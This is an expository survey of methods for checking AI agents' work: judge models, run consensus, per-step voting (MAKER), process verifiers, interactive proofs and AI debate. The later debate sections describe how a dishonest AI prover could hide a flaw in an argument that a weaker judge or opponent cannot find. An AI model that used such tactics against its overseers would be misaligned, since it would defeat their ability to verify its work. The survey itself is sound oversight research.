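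The reward had to account for most steps in a run being correct. A judge that calls every step correct has 100% accuracy on the correct steps and 0% on the wrong ones, for an average of 50%. The researchers multiplied the two accuracies instead of averaging them, which gives such a judge a reward of zero on any run with a mistake.

Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the larger models did. The researchers then used it to pick the highest-scoring of several recorded attempts at each task.

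| Share of tasks solved | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, single attempt | 81.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

The gain is seven or eight more tasks solved on Terminal-Bench and six more, out of 500, on SWE-bench Verified. The paper reports a larger gain on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 points, because it measures from Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 75.6% alone, rather than from the best single agent. On BixBench, a kind of work Scout was not trained on, using Scout to choose raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. Adding a judge doesn't always help, since each of the two Gemini models, used as a judge, gave a worse result on one benchmark than the best agent's single attempt.

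### When all the runs agree

A developer can compare an agent's runs with one another and trust what they have in common, instead of asking a judge to score each run. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VERIHARNESS* on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times, and the researchers compared its answers on 1,692 individual claims, such as a revenue figure.

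All ten runs agreed on 917 claims, and 34% of the agreed values were wrong. If errors were independent, ten runs that each got a claim wrong half the time would all be wrong on about one claim in a thousand, and they would rarely give the same wrong value. The runs share a model and source files, so they tend to misread the same document or overlook the same requirement.

When all ten runs agreed on a claim, their value was right 66% of the time. On the 775 disputed claims, the most common value was right 47% of the time, but at least one run had the right value 74% of the time. Over all the claims, a majority vote would therefore be right about 57% of the time, only nine percentage points less than when the runs were unanimous. A perfect choice among the ten answers would be right about 70% of the time, because none of the runs had the right answer for the remaining 30% of claims.

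VeriHarness, the system that Zhang and colleagues built on these findings, treats disputed and agreed claims differently. In their worked example, the task is to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two runs report $100 million, and a third reports $120 million. One copy of the model, the disagreement resolver, looks for evidence to decide between the two amounts. It finds that the first two runs used a draft and that the final report gives $120 million.

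A second copy, the consensus challenger, looks for ways the shared part of the answer could be wrong. It checks the source's metadata and finds that the currency should be euros. It also compares the task description with the outputs to find requirements that every run missed. A third copy reviews both sets of findings, picks the best run and corrects it. None of the copies has access to a reference answer or the grading criteria.

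The table gives the results with Claude Opus 4.8 in every role. "Perfect choice" is the score from always picking the best of the ten runs.

| Benchmark | Average single run | VeriHarness chooses | VeriHarness chooses and corrects | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 35.8 | 41.2 | 47.5 | 53.8 |
| Workspace-Bench Lite (office files) | 60.5 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
| WorkBuddy Bench (code, office and web) | 79.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 89.4 |
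| SpreadsheetBench 2 | 30.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 39.6 |
| JobBench (35 occupations) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 60.4 |

VeriHarness gained an average of 6.4 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Majority voting gained less than one point with either model. Another judge had the same access to files and tools, but not the VeriHarness procedure or its library of checking instructions. It gained about two points from choosing a run, roughly half as much as VeriHarness gained from choosing alone. Access to files and tools therefore helps, but the judge also needs guidance on what to check.

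AI models grade four of the five benchmarks, wholly or in part, and Claude Opus 4.8 itself grades Workspace-Bench Lite. If the same model is both judge and grader, it may make the same mistakes in both roles, which would inflate the score. SpreadsheetBench 2 avoids this problem because its grader recalculates the workbook and compares the cells with a reference. The gains there were 4.2 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.9 with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

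The improvement also depends on the software around the model. Inside Claude Code, choosing a run raised scores by 2.1 points on average instead of 4.1, and it did not raise the score on JobBench.

### Why better selection is not a guarantee

Scout and VeriHarness raise the share of tasks that end with a good output, but they don't identify which outputs are good. On APEX-Agents, VeriHarness with Claude Opus 4.8 produces an answer for every task, and 47.5% of the answers pass. A company that accepted them all would have complete coverage and a precision of 47.5%.

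Even a judge that always picks the best run would deliver a failing answer on 46% of the APEX-Agents tasks, because none of the ten runs on those tasks passes. Correcting the chosen run can help with some of these tasks, but the user still doesn't know which ones.

To raise precision, the judge must be able to refuse, which requires an absolute score and a threshold. Scout scores each run, and a company could calibrate a threshold on examples with known answers. VeriHarness gives no overall score, and Zhang and colleagues leave developing one to later work. VeriHarness lists the claims it could not settle, so a reviewer knows where to start, but an empty list doesn't show that the answer is right, because the challenger can miss an error that all the runs share.

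### Judges that share the generator's model

VeriHarness is the best evidence here that a model can usefully check its own work, since the same model produces, checks and corrects every output. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can succeed because the judge sees alternatives that the model did not consider in any single run, can concentrate on one claim at a time, and can look up evidence overlooked in the runs. In the APEX-Agents results they examined, the challenger also never rejected a claim that all the runs got right.

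However, most of the benefit came on tasks where the runs disagreed. On APEX-Agents, choosing with VeriHarness scored 6.1 points above the average run when the ten runs gave different answers, and 0.6 points above it when all ten gave the same answer. The challenger often failed because it stopped at the same point as the runs. In about 70% of the shared errors it did not correct, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error came in a later step.

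Earlier research supports this. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that found that models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, that their self-checks mostly confirm what they already wrote, and that a judge's errors correlate with those of other models in its family. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, describe ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry project in which GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated itself. GPT-4 is now very old, but the self-check results that Han cites suggest that the problem was not confined to it.

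A judge from another company is not fully independent either. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the votes of nine leading models together carried about as much information as two independent votes. The standard formula for equally correlated votes then gives a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges. With the TeamBench error rates and a 50% base rate, adding a second judge with that correlation would raise precision from 65% to 72%, compared with 78% for a fully independent one.

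It is less clear how much a company loses by using the generator's own model as the judge. Kim and colleagues do not report separate error rates for teams that used the same model as judge and executor. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used one model throughout, so their results show that self-checking can help, but not how it compares with using a different, equally skilled model as the judge.

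Part of the weakness seems to come from how the model checks, which developers can change without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite its own checking instructions based on where it had failed on practice tasks. When the model started with no instructions, this raised scores on separate test tasks by 11.0 points on APEX-Agents and 5.7 on SpreadsheetBench 2. In both cases, the model came up with the rule that a recalculation matching the other runs does not confirm the answer.

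## Checking every step: a million-move puzzle and the theory of imperfect step checks

A judge that reads a finished run can't stop an early mistake from spoiling the later work. A developer can instead check each step before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab that used this approach to complete a task of more than a million dependent steps without an error.

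The task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier tests had found that leading models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost never with more. An agent that gets 99.9% of moves right has less than one chance in 10^455 of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake, so restarting it until a final check passes is hopeless.

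### One call per move

MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model replies with a move and the new position, and both go into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out all earlier moves, so the model can't become confused by a long record of them.

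For each move, MAKER sends the same prompt repeatedly and accepts a reply once it has appeared k more times than any other. With k = 3, three identical replies are enough if they are the first three. If one of the first three differs from the other two, the leading reply must appear at least two more times.

Before counting a reply, MAKER discards it if it exceeds 750 tokens (word fragments) or breaks the required format. Many systems try to repair badly formatted replies, but Meyerson and colleagues suspected that whatever caused the formatting error had often made the answer wrong too. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding a reply wastes little computation because each reply covers only one move.

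### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each call gives the right answer with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that disagree with one another are easier to beat. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Therefore:

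odds that the accepted answer is right = (p / (1 − p))^k

Each vote of lead multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, just as an independent check does in Aksu's odds formula. Written as a probability, and extended to a task of s steps, this becomes:

step success = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

whole-task success = (step success)^s

If one call is right 99% of the time, a lead of three gives odds of 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. At those odds, the whole puzzle has roughly one expected error and a 34% chance of none. A lead of four gives odds of 96 million to 1.

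| Accuracy of one call | Whole puzzle, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.6% |

For a target t for whole-task success, the smallest sufficient lead is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p) / p), rounded up.

The required vote lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. At 99% accuracy per vote, raising k by one allows a task 99 times longer at the same reliability. For a 95% chance of completing the whole task correctly, k has to be 4 for a million steps and 6 for a billion.

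Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, so the total cost is about s × k/(2p − 1) times the price of one call. This cost grows as s ln s, whereas the cost with restarts grows exponentially. It also rises as accuracy falls. At 99% accuracy, a step needs about four calls, but at 60% it needs a lead of 42 and about 210 calls.

The formulas also show why MAKER requests only one move per call. Two replies of m moves agree only if all m moves match, which becomes rare as m grows, and the cost rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1). With a 95% target and 99% accuracy per move, requesting 100 moves per call would roughly double the total cost, and requesting 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000, even if the model stayed equally accurate in long replies.

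### The run

The team first tested several models on random single moves whose right answers are known. Accuracy barely changed as the number of disks increased. For the full puzzle, they chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because the formulas predicted it would be the cheapest of the proprietary models. A 95% target required k = 3.

MAKER then completed the puzzle with every move correct. After the third round of votes, the number of unsettled moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. Even a simpler rule, accepting the first answer to reach three votes, would have given a perfect solution.

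One perfect run is limited evidence that the next will be perfect. It shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about three accepted moves per million are wrong, but at that rate only about one run in 20 would be perfect. The case for expecting another success therefore depends mostly on the voting theory and on how well the recorded votes fit it.

### Conditions that the puzzle meets

The prompt supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the execution of a plan. In most long tasks the agent also has to find the plan, and voting on each step can't fix a plan that leads to the wrong result.

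In a preliminary experiment, the researchers let the model divide the work itself. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, and others voted on the proposals and the results. With a high enough k, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones. Multiplication splits neatly into smaller calculations, so these results don't show that a model could divide a software project equally well.

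The puzzle also allows answers to be compared exactly. Two correct replies contain the same move and the same position, so a program can count them as votes for one answer. Exact comparison can fail for code, because two correct versions of a function may have almost no lines in common. Meyerson and colleagues suggest asking a language model whether two answers are equivalent, but then the vote also depends on that model's errors.

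The most demanding condition is that, at every step, the right answer is more likely than any single wrong answer. Suppose that at one step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%. Voting then chooses the right answer 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10, so more votes make failure more likely.

If one step in a million is of this kind, a task of 1,048,575 steps has about a 35% chance of containing none. Increasing k therefore moves whole-task success towards 35% instead of 100%. Repeating the run doesn't help either, because the same step will fail again.

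### Errors that voters share

Before the full run, the team asked gpt-4.1-mini for the same 10,000 moves twice and found no move that was wrong both times. They took this as a sign that errors were independent enough for voting. But a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of three double errors per 10,000 moves, which would mean over 300 in the full puzzle.

Errors in the full run showed some correlation. If they had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the team counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies removed some of the excess.

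The hardest move, step 10,241, took 18 votes. The right answer was to move disk 2 from the third peg to the second. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong replies that the paper prints, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of the third peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg.

The wrong replies recorded the new position differently. One put disk 13 at the bottom of the peg and another at the top. MAKER compares positions as well as moves, so it counted these as two answers, which split the wrong votes. If the wrong replies had all recorded the same position, the right answer would have had to beat their combined total. The move was also illegal, because disk 2 was on top of the third peg. A few lines of code could have rejected it, but MAKER checks only a reply's length and format.

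If nearly every call had shared the same misreading, the result would have looked like a quick, unanimous decision. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses this problem for committees that accept or reject an output. In its model, a common random factor influences all the votes, and can do so more strongly for bad outputs than for good ones. Adding voters then never reduces the risk of a wrong decision to zero, and overwhelming approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a less lopsided vote.

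For example, suppose 20 judges each independently approve a good output with probability 90%. One bad output in ten has a flaw that no judge can see, so all 20 approve it. Each judge independently approves any other bad output with probability 30%. If half of all outputs are good, an output with 18 approvals is almost certainly good, but one with 20 has only a 55% chance of being good. This is because all 20 judges approve a good output only about 12% of the time, but they always approve a bad output with the hidden flaw.

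### Networks of checks that sometimes fail to answer

MAKER checks each move separately, but in many tasks one check covers several pieces of work, as when a test runs three functions together. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses systems with such shared checks using density evolution, a method engineers developed to predict how much of a damaged message an error-correcting code can restore.

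The model treats a task as many claims that are each true or false, such as "this step of the proof is valid". Some agents assess single claims, and others check small groups of claims. An agent may give no answer, a group check may return no verdict, and a message between two agents may get lost. Density evolution predicts the share of claims in a large network that remain unsettled after a given number of rounds.

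One of their examples is a four-step proof with an arithmetic slip in step 3. Two agents confirm steps 1 and 2, while the agents assigned to steps 3 and 4 give no answer. A group check of steps 1 and 4 passes, which confirms step 4. A group check of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and because steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, the error must be in step 3.

If the agent assigned to step 2 had also given no answer, the failed check could not have shown whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong, and more rounds of messages would not have helped. Coding theorists call a group of steps that stays unresolved in this way a stopping set. Another check that covered step 2 but not step 3 would distinguish the two, so a developer can gain more from checks that cover different but overlapping sets of steps than from repeating the same checks.

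The different failures also need separate measurements. In one calculated network, a 10% rate of lost messages alone left 33% of claims unsettled, while a 10% rate of missing verdicts alone left 15% unsettled. The predictions are accurate when the network has few short loops of checks and claims. In simulations with many such loops, the unsettled share was up to 4.7 times the predicted share.

The theory assumes that every answer that arrives is correct, which means a false-positive rate of zero. It therefore predicts how much work the checks can settle, not how much of the settled work is right. Proof checkers come close to meeting this assumption, but the AI judges in TeamBench accepted half of the failing work. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik cite MAKER as an example of the kind of cross-checking they study. MAKER's discarded replies fit their model, but its wrong votes, which are the errors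 that voting has to correct, do not.

### Catching, repairing and breaking steps

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a study by the company behind the business agent Leni, gives a formula that includes wrong verdicts. It describes a step check by four rates:

- **Catch rate c:** the share of wrong steps that the check flags, which is one minus its false-positive rate.
- **Fix rate r:** the share of flagged wrong steps that the agent then repairs.
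- **False-alarm rate f:** the share of correct steps that the check flags, which is its false-negative rate.
- **Breakage rate b:** the share of false alarms after which the agent's "correction" ruins a correct step.

If the agent gets a step right with probability p, the probability that the step is right after the check is

p′ = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r

and a task of n independent steps succeeds with probability (p′)^n. The check helps only if (1 − p) × c × r is greater than p × f × b.

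This condition becomes harder to meet as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct steps to break. Suppose a check catches 20% of errors, and 75% of those caught are then fixed. At 95% accuracy per step, the check helps as long as unnecessary corrections ruin fewer than about 0.8% of correct steps. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 0.15%.

A check that catches a share c of errors, fixes a share r of those it catches, and never damages correct work removes a share c × r of all errors. The agent can then complete tasks about 1/(1 − c × r) times as long with the same success rate, or about five times as long if both rates are 90%. In MAKER, each extra vote of lead required multiplies the possible length by 99 at 99% accuracy, but this assumes that the votes are independent.

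The company measured these rates on spreadsheet tasks. Leni edits a workbook, a separate program recalculates its formulas, and a small trained model compares the results with the instructions. Of 397 edited workbooks, 40 were wrong. The check flagged 8 of the wrong workbooks and none of the 357 correct ones. The agent repaired 6 of the 8.

The catch rate was therefore 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 35%, and the false-positive rate was 80%. Before the check, 89.9% of the workbooks were correct. Of those the check accepted on first inspection, 91.8% were correct. The overall score was 11 percentage points higher than that of the underlying model alone. Repairs accounted for 1.5 of those points, and better prompts and software accounted for the rest.

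In a separate internal run, the model that had edited the workbooks also did the comparing, and the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two. This is consistent with the weakness of self-checking found elsewhere, but the small trained model was specialised as well as independent, so self-checking may not explain the whole drop.

The check examined finished workbooks, so these rates are per task and may not apply to single steps. If they did, checking each step would raise the success rate of a 100-step task with 95% accuracy per step from 0.6% to 1.3%. The check raised no false alarms among 357 workbooks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which could make it harmful for an agent with 99% accuracy. The company predicts that step checks help more on longer tasks but has not tested this cleanly. It evaluated its own product, and nobody has replicated the results.

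### When small scoring errors add up

Some step checks give unfinished work a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study what happens when those scores are slightly wrong. They consider a language model that writes an output in H pieces and a final test that checks the finished output. In the simplest case, the ideal score for an unfinished output is the probability that it will pass the test if the model completes it on its own.

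With ideal scores, a developer can choose each piece with a probability proportional to the model's probability for that piece times the score of the resulting text. This gives the same distribution of finished outputs as restarting the model until the test passes, but without the restarts. In practice, the developer trains a second model to estimate the scores from sample continuations, and the estimates contain errors.

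The paper's first example shows how the errors accumulate. A model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, each equally likely at every position, and a string is correct if it contains no c. If strings are checked only at the end, about one in 4 × 10^17 strings of length 100 passes. Ideal step scores rule out every c immediately and leave a and b equally likely.

Now suppose the scorer overrates every unfinished string that ends in a by a factor of 1 + ε. Step-by-step selection then chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% if ε is 10%. The expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, but its random variation grows only as √H. The ratio of the two grows as ε√H, so the bias is easier to see in longer strings. The table shows this for ε = 10%.

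| Length | Average number of a's, ideal scores | Average number, biased scores | Standard deviation | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 19% |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 15.8 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 98% |

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum.

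All the strings in this example are still correct, but the scoring error changes which ones appear, which matters if a developer wants, say, a varied set of test cases. In the paper's second example, a scoring error also lowers quality. A model writes zeros and ones, ones are better, and ideal guidance would produce 73% ones. If each score reflects the string as it was one step earlier, it doesn't help choose the current digit, and step-by-step selection produces only 50% ones.

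### Going back at random

The late score is still useful because it shows whether the previous digit was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues use that information in an algorithm called VGB, which can delete pieces as well as add them. It generalises a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling and counting problems.

At each move, VGB does nothing with probability one half. Otherwise it either adds one of the possible next pieces or deletes the last one, choosing at random with these weights:

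- **Adding a piece:** the model's probability for that piece, times the score of the extended output.
- **Deleting the last piece:** the score of the current output.

VGB visits an overrated string more often, but the inflated score also makes it more likely to leave the string by deleting the last letter. These effects cancel, so over a long run, how often VGB visits a finished output depends only on the model's probability for that output and its final score. Errors in the intermediate scores affect how long VGB takes to reach these long-run frequencies. With late scores, a bad digit lowers the scores of everything that could follow it, so deletion becomes more likely.

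The main theorem assumes that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the ideal one. VGB then needs about H² × (1 + ε)^4 moves, ignoring constants and logarithms, to bring the distribution of finished outputs as close to the ideal one as desired. The error no longer grows with H, and ε doesn't have to be small. If scores are wrong by up to a factor of two, VGB needs about 16 times as many moves as it would with exact scores.

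A run can also stop at an unfinished output. The theorem guarantees a finished one with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so VGB may need a number of runs proportional to H, and about H³ moves in total. A modified version needs about H² moves. Both are far more than the H moves of step-by-step selection, but far fewer than the exponential number of restarts that a final check alone can require.

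The factor of 1 + ε must hold for every unfinished output, so a scorer breaks the assumption if it gives zero to even one output the model could still complete correctly. The assumption is still more lenient than Soh and Lim's pruning argument, which makes no allowance for inaccurate scores.

The theorem also assumes an exact final score. If the final test accepts wrong outputs, VGB will produce them as often as a method that simply restarts until the test passes. Good step scores therefore reduce the computing needed to reach the confidence ceiling but don't raise the ceiling.

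A second theorem does not require the final score to be exact, and it requires the intermediate scores to be accurate only on average over the outputs that ideal guidance would produce. Its guarantee is much weaker. For 100 pieces, an average error of 10% and a tolerance of 10%, the theorem guarantees only that VGB produces typical good outputs at least 1/58,000 as often as it should. A developer would still need many samples and a way to choose among them.

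Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the scores are known only to be accurate on average over the model's ordinary outputs. When good outputs are rare, a scorer can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the good ones. Measuring a step verifier on a random sample of an agent's runs therefore doesn't establish the condition that the theorem requires.

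An agent's steps can also be impossible to undo. A program can delete the last piece of a text, but it can't recover the only copy of an experiment that an agent has erased, as in the case Rahman and colleagues describe. Using VGB on such tasks would require an environment that can restore every earlier state.

### Experiments with backtracking

The experiments used small models and short outputs. On the a, b, c task with trained scores, VGB stayed closer to the ideal distribution than step-by-step selection did, and its advantage grew with length. In another artificial task, the scores were hard to learn at many positions but informative at others, like the late scores above. VGB found correct outputs in less time on this task, despite its extra moves, and its advantage again grew with length.

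The next test used strings of balanced brackets. The researchers trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, and it did poorly when asked to complete strings that began with 16 round ones. They compared VGB with methods that generate several candidate blocks and select among them, using a similar number of model calls. No setting of the other methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

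In the task closest to real programming, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a simple Python function. The researchers kept only the valid test cases and measured how far their lengths differed from the ideal distribution. The error was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for step-by-step selection. The differences in the test cases' data types and in the share of distinct test cases were within the noise.

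These programs departed from the theorem by stopping at the first finished output instead of running for the required number of moves, which saves time but can bias the results. VGB also usually needed more computation than step-by-step selection, and the experiments don't show whether its advantage would justify the extra computation on tasks that take an agent hours.

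## Short checks of long computations: interactive proofs and debate

MAKER made at least three model calls for every move, so checking took more calls than the work itself. For some problems, a verifier can confirm a long computation with a small fraction of the effort it took. A standard example is a test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

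### Freivalds' test

Suppose an agent multiplies two n by n tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and returns a table C as their product. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion if n is 1,000. To check C, the verifier draws a random list r of n zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. Each of these three products takes n² multiplications, so one round of the check takes about 3 million.

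If C is right, the two results always match, so the test accepts it. If C is wrong, the test accepts it with probability at most one half. Suppose C has a single wrong entry, in column 7. That entry affects the comparison only if the seventh number in r is one, which happens half the time. If other entries are also wrong, the effects can cancel out, but whatever the other numbers in r are, at least one of the two possible values of the seventh number still produces a mismatch.

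Twenty rounds reduce the false-positive rate to about one in a million and take 60 million multiplications, 6% as many as the schoolbook method. Even if only 1% of the agent's products were correct, 99.99% of the accepted products would be correct.

The rounds are independent because the verifier draws a new list each time, after the agent has handed over C. Every wrong product has at most a one-half chance of passing each round, not just the average one. An agent therefore can't learn to produce wrong answers that pass more often than that, as it can with a fixed test suite. Calling an AI judge twenty times doesn't give the same guarantee, because all the calls can miss the same error.

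### What interactive proofs require

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised this idea as *program checking*. A checker tests a program's answer to one input by running the program on related inputs. Suppose a program compares two networks and outputs "different", meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The checker picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels, and has the program compare the result with the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct program answers "same" when the checker picked the first network and "different" when it picked the second. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't show which network was picked, so the program's answer fits the pick only half the time. Repeating the test will almost certainly catch a wrong answer of "different", and the checker doesn't need its own method for comparing networks.

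An *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful *prover* that may be dishonest. The best-known theorem in this field, IP = PSPACE, shows that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Solving these problems may take exponentially long, but the verifier's time grows only as a fixed power of the input's length.

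The verifier turns the prover's claim into statements about polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so checking one point chosen at random from a million values detects the difference at least 99.99% of the time.

The verifier needs an exact mathematical description of the computation to write down these polynomials. Much of what agents do depends instead on human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists model this judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can query an oracle.

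*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single prover is enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the answers are wrong. A false result then requires many false answers, and the verifier can find one by spot checks. If the computation is unstable and its result depends on every one of a million unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all, because a single false one can change the result.

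For example, if more than 1% of the answers must be false to change the result, a random sample of 460 will include a false one at least 99% of the time. The same sample size works for ten thousand judgments or ten million. The verifier must also confirm that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly, and most of the protocol is for this purpose. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also limits its results to robust computations.

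### Debate about one step

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another approach, in which two AI models debate a question in front of a weaker judge. Their theorem allows oracles but assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption in 2023 for work that a person could check by reading a complete record of it.

In the simplest version, model A writes out every step of the work. Model B then names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, using the few earlier steps it depends on. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong given the steps before it, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work. If every step is right, any objection by B fails. The honest side therefore always wins, however much computing power its opponent has.

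Human judgments are rarely this clear-cut, so the full protocol uses probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, A reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For one study, A estimates a 75% probability that a person would see such a flaw. The two models then jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1 that neither can steer, and A records the study as flawed if the number is at most 0.75.

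If B disputes the estimate, human raters answer the question about this one study. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and B wins if it is far off, such as 40%. The raters don't have to look at any other study or at the statistical analysis. If B never objects, A's final answer stands.

The theorem gives the resources needed for a task of T steps in which each question to the raters is at most l symbols long. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgment.

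| Quantity | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Computing by each honest debater | grows as K² × T × log T |
| Computing by the judge | grows as K² + l × log T |
| Questions to human raters | grows as K² |
| Probability that a correct "yes" wins | at least 60% |
| Probability that a wrong "yes" wins | at most 40% |

The number of questions put to raters does not depend on T, so a longer task needs no more human judgment if K stays the same. One debate is weak evidence, since it may multiply the odds of a correct answer by only 1.5. But these limits hold against any opponent, so repeating the debate and taking the majority result reduces the error, as repetition does in Freivalds' test. About 130 debates reduce both error rates to 1%.

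### The stability condition

K is the largest factor by which the computation can amplify a change in the raters' answers. If the probability of every answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than K points.

Suppose the result is the majority among a large number of independent judgments, each with an 80% probability of "yes". To reverse the majority, the probabilities would have to fall by about 30 points, so K is only a little over 3. Now suppose a contract is acceptable only if raters approve all of its 1,000 clauses. If the probability of approval falls from 100% to 99.9% for every clause, the probability that all of them pass falls to 37%. K is close to 1,000, and K² is far more than the number of clauses, so reading the whole contract would take less human effort. In general, the theorem saves human effort only if K grows more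 slowly than the square root of T. The simple version, in which every judgment is certain, doesn't have this problem, because B can point to the one bad clause.

The constants in the proof are also very large. Even when K is 1, the judge has to draw about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment, because the protocol must detect differences of a fraction of a percentage point. With a tighter proof, far fewer samples might be enough. The theorem shows how the amount of work grows, but it doesn't establish that such a debate would be practical.

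The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can predict human judgments accurately, and it treats those judgments as ground truth. If both models overlook the same wrong step, neither disputes it. This matters most after training, when the proposal is to run the debate without human raters and trust A's output unless B objects. Acceptance then depends on B's ability to find errors, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests a second copy of A would be a poor choice for B.

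### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step can be impractical. A coding agent, for example, would have to document every part of its program in enough detail to answer any objection. In a recursive debate, A instead splits its claim into a few subclaims, B challenges one of them, and A splits that one again. After a few rounds, the dispute is narrow enough for a person to settle. A debate about a large code change might end with a dispute over which version of a library the company has installed.

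The *obfuscated arguments problem* is that a dishonest A can split an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for B to check. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both models can quickly establish that it isn't prime, but the standard test for this doesn't reveal the factors. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but B can't find out which without factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If B has to guess one of ten ranges in each of five rounds, its chance of reaching the false step is about 1 in 100,000.

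*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires B to find the flaw. A, now called the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, and B, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then chooses the subclaim for the next round and earns a reward only if it correctly predicts whether B's estimate is too high or too low.

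In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each range a 90% probability of containing no factor. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimate is only 10 points too low. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

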